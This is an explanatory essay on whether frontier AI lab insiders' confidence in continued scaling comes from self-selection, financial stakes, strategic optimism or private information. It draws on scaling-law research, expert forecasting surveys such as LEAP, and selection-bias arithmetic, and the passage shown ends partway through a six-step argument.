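# Self-selection and financial stakes behind AI insiders' confidence in continued scaling

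## Scaling forecasts, insiders and four explanations for their confidence

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a system by using more computing power (compute) to train or run it, usually along with more data and a larger model. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their employees, leaders and investors, here called insiders, tend to say in public that scaling will keep producing better systems.

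AI insiders know as much about scaling as anyone, but they also gain or lose money and standing depending on whether it continues, or whether other people believe it will. An outsider who hears a confident forecast from a lab therefore has to decide whether to give it less weight than the same forecast from an equally informed person with no stake in the answer. That decision depends on where the confidence comes from and what exactly the lab is forecasting.

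### What a scaling law is

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions.

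Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes and found that the loss fell along a power law as compute grew:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. For a model that starts with a loss of 3.0 (an invented figure), this would raise the typical probability it gives to the right token from about 5% to about 7%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. These returns diminish steeply, but the relation impressed people because it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

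Kaplan and colleagues knew that the line had to bend somewhere. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero, and their equations gave contradictory predictions beyond around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 operations a second.) Later researchers often add a floor to the formula, so that only the loss above it shrinks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a scaling law that way and treats it as a local empirical model, valid over the measured range.

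The law has remained accurate within that range. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published exponents, nearly all of which are close to 0.05 when researchers fit a power law with no floor. The survey also describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

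All of this concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Labs now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, RL compute rose more than tenfold between two successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3. Their own experiments gave a curve with a different shape:

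R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, A is its ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. The result is an S-curve in which R rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The ceiling can change, and one change to numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

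An insider addressed the same subject in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel remarked that RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei, who guided the 2020 project at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, replied that his company sees the same scaling in RL that it saw in pre-training. On a wide variety of tasks, he said, scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of training time.

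Patel overstated it a little, since Khatri and colleagues had already published, but their law has a ceiling and Amodei's account doesn't mention one. Both could be right, because the middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve typically flattens only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. A lab that sees a straight line can't tell from that alone how much further it will continue. The public tests of extrapolation are also modest. Khatri and colleagues predicted runs two to three times longer than the ones they had fitted, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found predictions highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but less reliable in coding and planning. The prediction of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of ten thousand.

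The third way to use compute is at run time, by letting a finished model work longer on each answer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, combined all three in *Three Observations* (2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This claim about intelligence is much bigger than the one about loss.

### Four things "scaling will continue" can mean

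A person who says that scaling will continue may mean any of these:

1. Prediction error will keep falling as compute grows.
2. Useful abilities will keep growing.
3. AI will reach human level by some date.
4. The money spent on compute will earn a return.

The evidence above for falling error is good. But Kaplan and colleagues listed as an open question whether a lower loss would improve performance on language tasks that matter.

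Language models have broadly improved, but their progress on individual tasks is less consistent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, report that scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

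That 39% is only limited evidence against scaling. It measures how predictable the improvement is, so a task on which models fail for years and then suddenly succeed counts as irregular, even though the success supports the case for scaling. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work showing that loss does correspond to capability as long as the pre-training data stays the same, but a lab that changes its data between one model and the next can't rely on that result. Claims that abilities are growing therefore need evidence other than the loss curve, and there is plenty of it.

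A forecast of human-level AI by a given date also assumes that abilities will keep growing, that they will be the right abilities, and that they will arrive in time. Sarma and colleagues separate the question of whether scaling continues from the question of whether it suffices, and they treat the pair as the central disagreement in the field. Forecasts also depend on how "human level" is worded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. Asked the same about every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. These are very nearly the same event, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the 69-year gap. Forecasts have generally moved earlier since the survey.

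On whether the spending pays off, Amodei is a useful witness, because he keeps it apart from the rest. He told Patel that he puts 90% on getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Yet Fortune (2026) quotes him explaining why he won't buy compute as if the revenue were equally certain: had Anthropic committed to $1 trillion of it and then earned only $800 billion, nothing could keep the company from bankruptcy. A person can be nearly sure of the technology and still lose everything by being somewhat wrong about the customers. (Factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it showed up in productivity across American manufacturing, as Sarma and colleagues point out, though they add that software spreads faster.)

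The support gets weaker further down the list. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of scaling-law continuation as medium, and that of specific timeline predictions and economic forecasts as low. This ordering seems right, although the ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and language models from three frontier labs did the primary drafting of the study, with humans directing and checking.

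A forecaster can move down the list from one claim to the next without noticing. In his essay, Altman starts from scaling laws that are "accurate over many orders of magnitude", which is true of loss, but he applies them to intelligence. By his third observation, he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. Each step sounds like a restatement of the one before, and none requires dishonesty. But loss could keep falling on schedule while investors lose their money, so describing the loss curve doesn't answer a question about investors' returns.

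### Four explanations for an insider's confidence

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab holds unvested shares, which she will own outright only if she stays for another two years. At a conference she says, "Scaling isn't slowing down, and within three years a model will do most of my job." Her first claim could be about models' error or their abilities, and her second is about timing. The value of her shares depends mostly on whether the spending on scaling pays off. Why does she make these claims?

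Perhaps she has thought so since she was a student, and that's why she applied. This is self-selection, in which people who already believe in scaling are more likely to join a frontier lab, fund one or stay at one. If so, her shares didn't affect her judgement, and her original reasons may even have been excellent. But a listener learns little from hearing her say this at her lab, because the doubters went to work elsewhere. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable her statement is if the claim is true than if it's false, is close to one. Five hundred colleagues who agree with her add much less evidence than five hundred independent opinions would.

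Motivated belief affects her after she arrives. She wants the claim to be true, so she checks disappointing results for bugs and accepts pleasing ones without the same scrutiny. She is sincere, and would tell her sister the same thing and make plans around it. But her estimate has drifted towards the outcome that would make her shares worth a great deal.

Alternatively, she may privately think six years is likelier than three, but say three because recruits and investors are listening, hedged forecasts spread less widely, and her employer rewards people who sound sure. This is strategic optimism, in which a speaker sounds more confident than she is. It differs from motivated belief because she has an accurate forecast but doesn't share it with the audience.

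The insider may also be confident because she has private information. For example, an unreleased model may have finished a piece of work last month that used to take her a week, and she isn't allowed to say so. If her confidence is based on information like this, an outsider who discounts it because she owns shares is making a mistake, and should give it more weight than the opinion of a disinterested professor who has seen only the public models.

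The insider's sentence is the same under each explanation, so studying it won't show which one is right. The explanations differ in how her confidence would respond if something about her situation changed.

| Explanation | She leaves and sells her shares | She answers anonymously | She is scored for accuracy | Events later test the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Confidence stays, since it came before the shares | No change | Little change; she would bet on it | She does no better than outsiders who believed the same thing |
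| Motivated belief | Confidence fades, perhaps slowly | No change, since she means it | Some fall, if the score makes her look harder at bad news | Forecasts err towards optimism, and more so for people with more at stake |
| Strategic optimism | Public confidence drops to what she really thinks | Confidence drops | Confidence drops | Public forecasts err towards optimism; private ones needn't |
| Private information | Confidence stays at first, then her knowledge goes stale | No change | No change, or she becomes more exact | She beats equally able outsiders, most clearly on the near future |

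Anonymous surveys are the cleanest test for strategic optimism, because it is the only one of the four explanations under which a promise of secrecy should change insiders' forecasts. Checking whether insiders' forecasts change after they sell their shares helps to separate motivated belief from self-selection. Only a track record can show that insiders' private information makes their forecasts more accurate.

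Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. A researcher who has stopped believing in scaling is more likely to leave her company and sell her shares, so her lower confidence afterwards may have caused the sale rather than resulted from it. Employees may doubt that an anonymous survey is really anonymous. Scoring forecasts works for questions that resolve soon, but forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet. Forecasts about scaling also mostly turn out right or wrong together, so if scaling goes well for five years, every optimist will look well informed, including those who knew nothing.

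More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. A researcher may have joined a lab because she already believed in scaling, grown more attached to the belief as her shares gained value, overstated it in public, and had a real result in mind throughout. Amodei told Patel that he has held the same hypothesis about compute since 2017, before Anthropic existed, and that in 2019 he gave it a 50% chance of being right. He now says 90%. Self-selection can explain why someone with that hunch came to lead a frontier lab, but not why his confidence rose. Over the same years, the public evidence improved, he saw results that outsiders didn't, and he came to lead a company whose value depends on his being right. The interview doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the increase. The 50% figure is also his own recollection and may not refer to quite the same claim as the 90%.

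## How much more confident insiders are than other experts

Amodei's 90% is one chief executive's estimate. The largest comparison so far between people who work for companies like his and other experts found hardly any difference in their confidence.

### A panel that found no gap

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey's first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and to 1,400 members of the public.

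The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and adds prizes for accuracy. Every question has detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Murphy and colleagues quote panellists without naming them, so a lab employee who exaggerates on LEAP gains no reputation from it and may lose a prize. If insiders' public confidence were mostly strategic optimism, they should express less confidence on LEAP than they do in public.

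For fourteen of the questions, one end of the scale clearly means faster AI progress. They include the best AI score on a hard mathematics test, the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, and the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. Most ask about several dates, and many ask for pessimistic, central and optimistic figures, which makes 68 forecasts in all. Four groups of experts form six pairs, so Murphy and colleagues could make 408 comparisons.

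Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that two groups with identical views would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the groups don't differ systematically, and that this raises questions about the popular idea that AI company employees are the optimists.

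The count of 32 doesn't establish a real excess over the 20 expected by chance, because the same people answered every question, and someone who is bullish about 2027 is usually bullish about 2030 too. The 408 results are therefore correlated, and the total could easily be well above or below 20 by luck. Also, only half of the comparisons (204) involve industry. The rest compare other groups, such as economists and computer scientists, and have no bearing on insiders.

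### What the panel could have missed

Finding no gap is only informative if the survey would have found one that existed. Murphy and colleagues warn that their group comparisons have less power than those using the whole panel. Power is the chance that a test detects a real gap of a given size, and researchers usually want it to be at least 80%. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest gap that meets this standard is roughly

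d = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here d is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely individual answers spread. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With 76 industry employees and 68 economists, d comes to 0.47. (The formula is for comparing averages. Murphy and colleagues used a test based on ranks, for which the figure would be slightly different.)

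One of LEAP's questions shows what 0.47 means in practice. It describes a "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and asks what share of panellists will say in 2030 that this scenario matches reality best. The middle half of experts answered between 10% and 30%. If the answers followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 15 percentage points, and 0.47 of that is about 7 points. So if economists said 20% on average and industry employees said 27%, the test would catch the difference four times in five. It would miss smaller differences more often. (The answers are predicted vote shares, although many readers took them for probabilities. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reworded its report after critics objected.)

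Single rounds were even less able to detect a gap, because not everyone answered each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) included 57 industry professionals and 60 economists, which raises the smallest detectable gap to 0.52.

The makeup of the industry group is a bigger problem. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Another 21 worked for other leading or heavily funded AI companies, or had helped to build a leading model. The other 35 were included in other ways, such as through referrals.

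Suppose only the 20 employees of the five companies are biased, by an amount b. Because the other 56 are unbiased, the industry average moves by only b × 20/76. For that shift to reach 0.47 standard deviations, b would have to be about 1.8, much larger than any ordinary bias. The average employee of the five companies would then be more optimistic than about 96% of economists and would answer about 26 points higher on the scenario question.

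This calculation slightly understates what LEAP can show, though, because it treats the panel as if it had made only one comparison. If industry employees were 0.47 standard deviations more optimistic on every question, about 80% of the 204 comparisons involving them should have been significant. Even if all 32 significant results involved industry, they would make up only 16% of those comparisons. An unlucky sample could explain some of the shortfall, since the same people answered throughout, but a gap of half a standard deviation between the whole industry and everyone else looks unlikely.

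The same reasoning gives a tighter limit for the 20 employees of the leading companies. If they were biased by 0.6 standard deviations, the industry average would shift by about 0.16, which a test of this size would detect roughly one time in six. So the results are compatible with these employees being 0.6 standard deviations more optimistic than other experts. On the scenario question, that would be about 9 percentage points, such as answering 29% instead of 20%. This is a rough ceiling rather than an estimate, and the true figure could be zero. Comparing the 20 directly with the 68 economists would be a better test, because it would reliably detect a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations and the rest of the industry group would not dilute that gap.

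People at the labs behind the most compute-intensive models made up 18% of those the institute set out to survey but only 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave these lab employees' answers extra weight, raising their share to 16%, and the headline forecasts barely moved. That suggests lab employees' forecasts weren't far from those of other respondents. But the same weighting cut the share of people with ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on risks from AI, from 28% to 12%. If both groups expect fast progress, the two changes would have partly cancelled out.

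### The same scenarios, put to economists and AI staff

A second survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), had fewer participants but took much more of their time. Experts spent eight hours on the questionnaire on average and received $100 an hour. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and its final sample included 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals.

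Respondents divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In most analyses, Karger and colleagues combine the industry and policy professionals into one group of "AI experts". The ranges below cover the middle half of each group's answers.

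| Group | People | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 17–60% | 32–65% | 7–20% |
| AI experts (industry and policy) | 52 | 17–60% | 30–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 30–66% | 30–55% | 5–15% |
| General public | 401 | 20–60% | 30–55% | 5–25% |

The AI experts and the economists gave almost the same forecasts. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters were a little more cautious, with 45.0% on slow and 12.6% on rapid. The public put 18.1% on rapid, more than the economists did, so confidence in fast progress doesn't rise steadily with closeness to the technology.

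AI experts and economists differ more about the economy than about AI. Assuming the rapid scenario comes true, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Without that assumption, they expected 2.5% and 3.0%. For the years up to 2030, both groups expected 2.5%.

Karger and colleagues describe the differences between groups as small relative to the disagreement within them. The pooled forecasts for the late 2040s, which include each person's own uncertainty, have a standard deviation of 2.17 points of growth for economists, 2.29 for AI experts, and 2.24 for the two groups together. If the groups were far apart, pooling them would have produced a wider spread than either has alone. A half-point gap between two groups of equal size would account for only about 1% of the total variance.

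But most of that variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between forecasters. Without that uncertainty, the standard deviation between forecasters' expected growth rates is roughly 1.2 points. Half a point is then about 0.4 of a standard deviation, close to the size of gap that LEAP's comparisons could easily miss. Knowing that someone works in AI does little to help predict their forecast, but the groups' averages can still differ by enough to matter to an investor.

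On this evidence, AI experts and economists agree on how fast AI abilities will grow but disagree on what those abilities will do to the economy. In the earlier list, this means they agree on the second claim about scaling but not the fourth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge, however, that two people can both say "rapid" and picture different AI systems. An AI expert who imagines systems far beyond the scenario's threshold will forecast more economic growth, and this disagreement about AI will look like one about economics.

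The survey has the same weakness as LEAP as a measure of insiders' views. Policy researchers make up nearly half of the AI experts, and the industry professionals may include few people from frontier labs. Karger and colleagues invited 454 people at companies with leading models and 1,755 at heavily funded AI companies, counting duplicates. Thirty industry professionals finished the survey. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may also lack the most extreme believers in rapid progress.

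### Interviews that did find a divide

Interviews with a much smaller group point the other way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or at nonprofits. The interviews covered whether AI will take over AI research and whether this would set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

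Field and colleagues report an "epistemic divide" between frontier lab researchers and academics, who were more sceptical about explosive growth. The two groups still had much in common. Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path: AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually does science. One professor expected that humans would become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies would try to remove them. The researchers' predictions differed on what would happen after AI could develop AI on its own.

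That makes the divide narrower than it first seems. An academic can expect scaling to keep producing better systems for years and still doubt that progress will explode. The interviews with insiders covered one of the most ambitious claims about AI, where opinions can differ most because there is the least evidence. LEAP included questions about driverless taxis and electricity use, on which a lab employee may have no strong view or special knowledge. If insiders' extra confidence is mainly about AI improving itself, questions about taxis would barely reveal it.

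However, the sample can't support strong conclusions. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, some from a training programme in AI safety. Field and colleagues also sought out critics, but academics who study self-improving AI probably take the idea more seriously than academics in general. The gap between labs and universities as a whole could therefore be wider than the gap in this sample.

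The gap could also be due to chance. By the formula above, comparing seven people with nine reliably detects only a gap of 1.4 standard deviations or more. Interviews are also harder to analyze because someone has to judge each person's position. The first author identified the themes, and the team used Claude to sort participants into categories for the charts, with an option to mark a position as unclear. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose researchers Field and colleagues set out to interview. There is no particular reason to think this biased the results, but human readers who didn't know where participants worked would have been a safer choice.

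### Why the answers differ

The gap looks widest for the people who run the labs. Murphy and colleagues say that lab leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

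People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. After including the 20% chance of no such agreement this century, the chance of agreement reaches 50% in the late 2050s, based on linear interpolation between the published figures. The chance by 2039 falls to about 20%.

The leaders' and the panel's forecasts are at least two decades apart, but they are for different events. To count as AGI for LEAP, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that this has happened. A chief executive who talks of AI that is better than almost everyone at almost everything is using a looser test, which doesn't require a panel's agreement. In the survey by Grace and colleagues,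 a change of wording moved the median by decades. Some of the gap between the leaders and the panel is surely a real difference of opinion, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody has asked the leaders LEAP's question.

The panel's dates don't show that the leaders are wrong, either. Earlier panels have underestimated AI progress, and forecasters who don't work in AI have recently moved closer to the leaders' view. In the 2025 rounds, superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on 26% of the forecasts and more on only 4%. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale for the Forecasting Research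 Institute in both years, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

People whose careers don't depend on AI therefore gained more confidence over those nine months than the experts did. Amodei's rise from 50% to 90% took place over a longer period, but it is weak evidence of bias if disinterested people were also becoming more confident.

Who agrees to take part also affects the result. Of the 1,640 people from industry on LEAP's sampling lists, 57 (3.5%) completed a survey. The rate was about 8.5% among the computer scientists and economists, and 11% among policy researchers. Lab employees may be too busy, too well paid for $167 a survey to matter, or worried about revealing confidential information. Those who decline could be the people most convinced that AGI is near, who work weekends because of it, or people with doubts they don't want to put in writing. Weighting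 can restore the labs' share of the panel, but it corrects for these refusals only if the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't.

Leaders speaking in public sound far more confident than the panels do when answering anonymously, while employees who answered LEAP gave answers similar to everyone else's. Strategic optimism would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if everyone were candid and the most confident people rose to run the companies. The interviews are weak evidence against strategic optimism as the full explanation, since Field and colleagues promised anonymity and still found lab researchers less sceptical than academics. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to ask the same insiders the same question both publicly and anonymously.

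## Self-selection: how believers in scaling gathered in the labs

Lab leaders could be sincere and still sound more confident about scaling than other experts. Self-selection, in which people who believe in scaling are more likely to join the labs, can make a group much too confident even if none of its members is dishonest or swayed by money.

### An overconfident group of honest people

Suppose a hundred researchers estimate the chance that scaling will produce human-level AI within ten years, and the correct estimate given all the evidence is 30%. Some of them guess too high and others too low, but their average is 30%. Then the ten most optimistic, who average 55%, start a company together. The company's average estimate is now 25 points too high, even though nobody has lied, changed their mind or received any shares yet. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by the AI forecasting research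 group AI Impacts, makes the general point that if forecasters are unbiased but noisy, and only the most optimistic enter a field, the field's views will be biased towards optimism.

The same thing can happen when one person chooses a career. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considered people who pick whichever action they think is most likely to succeed. They are more likely to pick an action whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for options that are equally good, when a person's estimates of them contain random errors. With three options, the person overestimates the best-looking one by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and with thirty, by about two. So a student who compares several approaches to AI and devotes her career to the one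 that looks most promising has probably overrated it.

She overrated it before she chose it, so this effect differs from motivated belief. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if they didn't know about the effect, and ended up too optimistic about the options they chose. In practice, self-selection and motivated belief can be hard to tell apart. Van den Steen shows that people who choose in this way will also credit their successes to their decision and blame their failures on outside causes. A lab researcher who blames a disappointing training run on a bug may therefore be influenced by the shares she owns, or she may have believed in scaling so firmly from the start that a bug seems to her the most likely cause.

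The same argument applies to researchers who chose other approaches. An academic who has spent twenty years on something other than scaling probably overrated it when she chose it, so her doubts about scaling aren't a neutral standard either.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic gathered believers

When Sam Altman began recruiting for what became OpenAI, most researchers didn't want to be associated with artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him. He pursued Ilya Sutskever, who became a cofounder and chief scientist. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years*, Altman recalls that the pitch was just to come and build AGI, and says it worked because "you filter out 99% of the world" and keep only the talented, original thinkers.

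It would certainly have filtered out most people, but it selected for belief more directly than for talent. A brilliant researcher who thought AGI was fifty years away had little reason to accept. (Altman was also looking back from a time when the company had succeeded, which makes any hiring policy look wise.)

Believing in AGI doesn't require believing in scaling, and OpenAI's early staff tried several routes. Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2017 he wrote a document there called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It wasn't specifically about language models. Other researchers at the time were working on robotics, on reasoning as a separate problem, or on reinforcement learning for games such as Go and Dota. (He also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, which would date the document to 2018.)

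In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law, which put the belief in scaling into measurable terms. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and all ten authors, including Amodei, listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Amodei later said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and a group within OpenAI were among the first to recognise what scaling could do, and that this group eventually became his cofounders at Anthropic. They left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, another of the ten authors, were among Anthropic's founders.

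People on both sides of this departure believed in scaling. OpenAI kept scaling, and Anthropic became a second frontier lab whose founders had helped discover the scaling law its plans depended on. Its chief executive is unusually optimistic even among insiders, and told Big Technology that he is "one of the most bullish" about AI improving very fast.

A leader with strong beliefs affects who applies. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2001) models employees who develop projects and managers who decide which to carry out. An employee gains only if her manager approves her project and it succeeds, so she does best under a manager who believes in the same kind of project.

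Suppose the head of one lab gives scaling a 90% chance of being the right approach, and the head of another gives it 40% and the alternative 60%. If a researcher gives scaling a probability p, her prospects are proportional to 0.9 × p in the first lab and to 0.6 × (1 − p) in the second, where she would work on the alternative. These are equal when p is 0.4. A researcher who gives scaling 45% will therefore join the first lab, even though she thinks the alternative is likelier to be right, because its more confident head will approve more of her work.

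A confident leader attracts some doubters as well as believers, but Van den Steen notes that this result largely disappears when firms can hire only a limited number of people. A lab with far more applicants than jobs can fill its jobs with people who agree with its leader. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed remarked that "deep believers" join the labs, which fits this account.

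People who lose faith in an approach may also leave. The best-known case is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief scientist when Fortune (2024) listed him among the research leaders who thought AGI was still decades away. He had argued for years that language models wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence, and at the end of 2025 he left to start a company with a rival approach. His exit made Meta's remaining staff slightly more optimistic on average. But he had worked there for about twelve years, so a large AI company can evidently employ a prominent sceptic for a long time.

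Believers can leave the labs too. The same Fortune article covers the departure of AGI safety researchers from OpenAI, one of whom complained that the company was marginalising people who focused on preparing for AGI. People with that focus presumably take AGI seriously. These accounts show that sorting by belief happened when the labs were founded, but not how strong it still is or whether departures have made the labs more optimistic overall.

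### How much of the gap is error

Some simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose beliefs about scaling follow a bell curve across the field, and the most optimistic people join a lab. Their average belief will be above the field's by

gap = φ(z) / p

Here p is the share of the field that joins, z is the cutoff in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that cutoff. If the top 5% join, z is 1.645 and φ(z) is 0.103, so the gap is 0.103 / 0.05, or 2.06 standard deviations.

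Only part of this gap is error, because some people are optimistic for good reasons. Suppose each person's belief is the sum of two independent parts: knowledge (what she has learned from the evidence) and temperament (how hopeful she would be whatever the evidence showed). When someone's optimism is far above average, each part's average share of the gap equals its share of the variance across the field. If temperament accounts for half the variance, then half of the gap of 2.06 standard deviations, or 1.03, is error.

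| Who joins | Gap between joiners and field | Error if temperament is a quarter of the variance | Error if it is half | Error if it is three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 1.55 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Suppose a field expects human-level AI in 2050 on average, with a standard deviation of ten years. The 5% with the earliest forecasts would expect it in about 2029 on average. A listener should adjust that date to about 2040 if temperament accounts for half the variance in forecasts, but only to about 2035 if it accounts for a quarter. Temperament's true share is unknown, and it matters as much as how selective the lab is. A lab that takes the earliest 1% of a well-informed field, where temperament accounts for a quarter of the variance, has about the same error as one that takes the earliest 20% of a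 field where it accounts for half.

The calculation favors the joiners in one respect, because it treats everything they know as sound. But people who by chance see the most encouraging results are more likely to join, so some of what the joiners seem to know will be due to which results they happened to see.

Selection also makes opinions within the group more alike. Among the top 5%, opinions vary about 37% as much as they do across the whole field. Someone who moves from a university to such a lab may mistake her new colleagues' agreement for further evidence.

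Real labs can't be as selective about belief as this example. The LEAP results were compatible with employees of five leading companies being up to about 0.6 standard deviations more optimistic than other experts. If those employees had all come from the top 5%, the gap would have been 2.06, and the survey would very probably have detected it. Selection on belief is weaker in practice because people also choose jobs for pay, colleagues and location, and labs hire for skill. If r is the correlation between people's belief in scaling and their tendency to end up at a lab, the gap for the top 5% shrinks from 2.06 to r × 2.06. A gap of 0.6 implies an r of about 0.3.

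If temperament accounts for half the variance, the error is about 0.3 standard deviations, or four to five percentage points on LEAP's question about the rapid scenario. This is close to an upper limit for ordinary lab employees, assuming the few who answered the survey think like the rest. It doesn't apply to founders and chief executives, who went through much stricter selection.

### A twenty-year gap in old predictions

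An earlier attempt to measure this bias produced a much larger figure. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI experts' predictions of human-level AI are probably too early, and that the error could be decades. The argument has six steps:

1. Predictions about AI depend partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as general optimism.
2. Optimists are likelier to go into AI, and within AI, those who expect human-level systems soon are likelier to work on AGI.
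3. The predictions come from personal judgement rather than a procedure that others could check, so nothing removes the extra optimism.
4. AGI researchers predicted human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did.
5. Most of the other likely causes of this gap would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier, so the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap.
6. Selection also makes the people left outside a little too pessimistic, but they are a much larger group, so most of the bias belongs to the AGI researchers.

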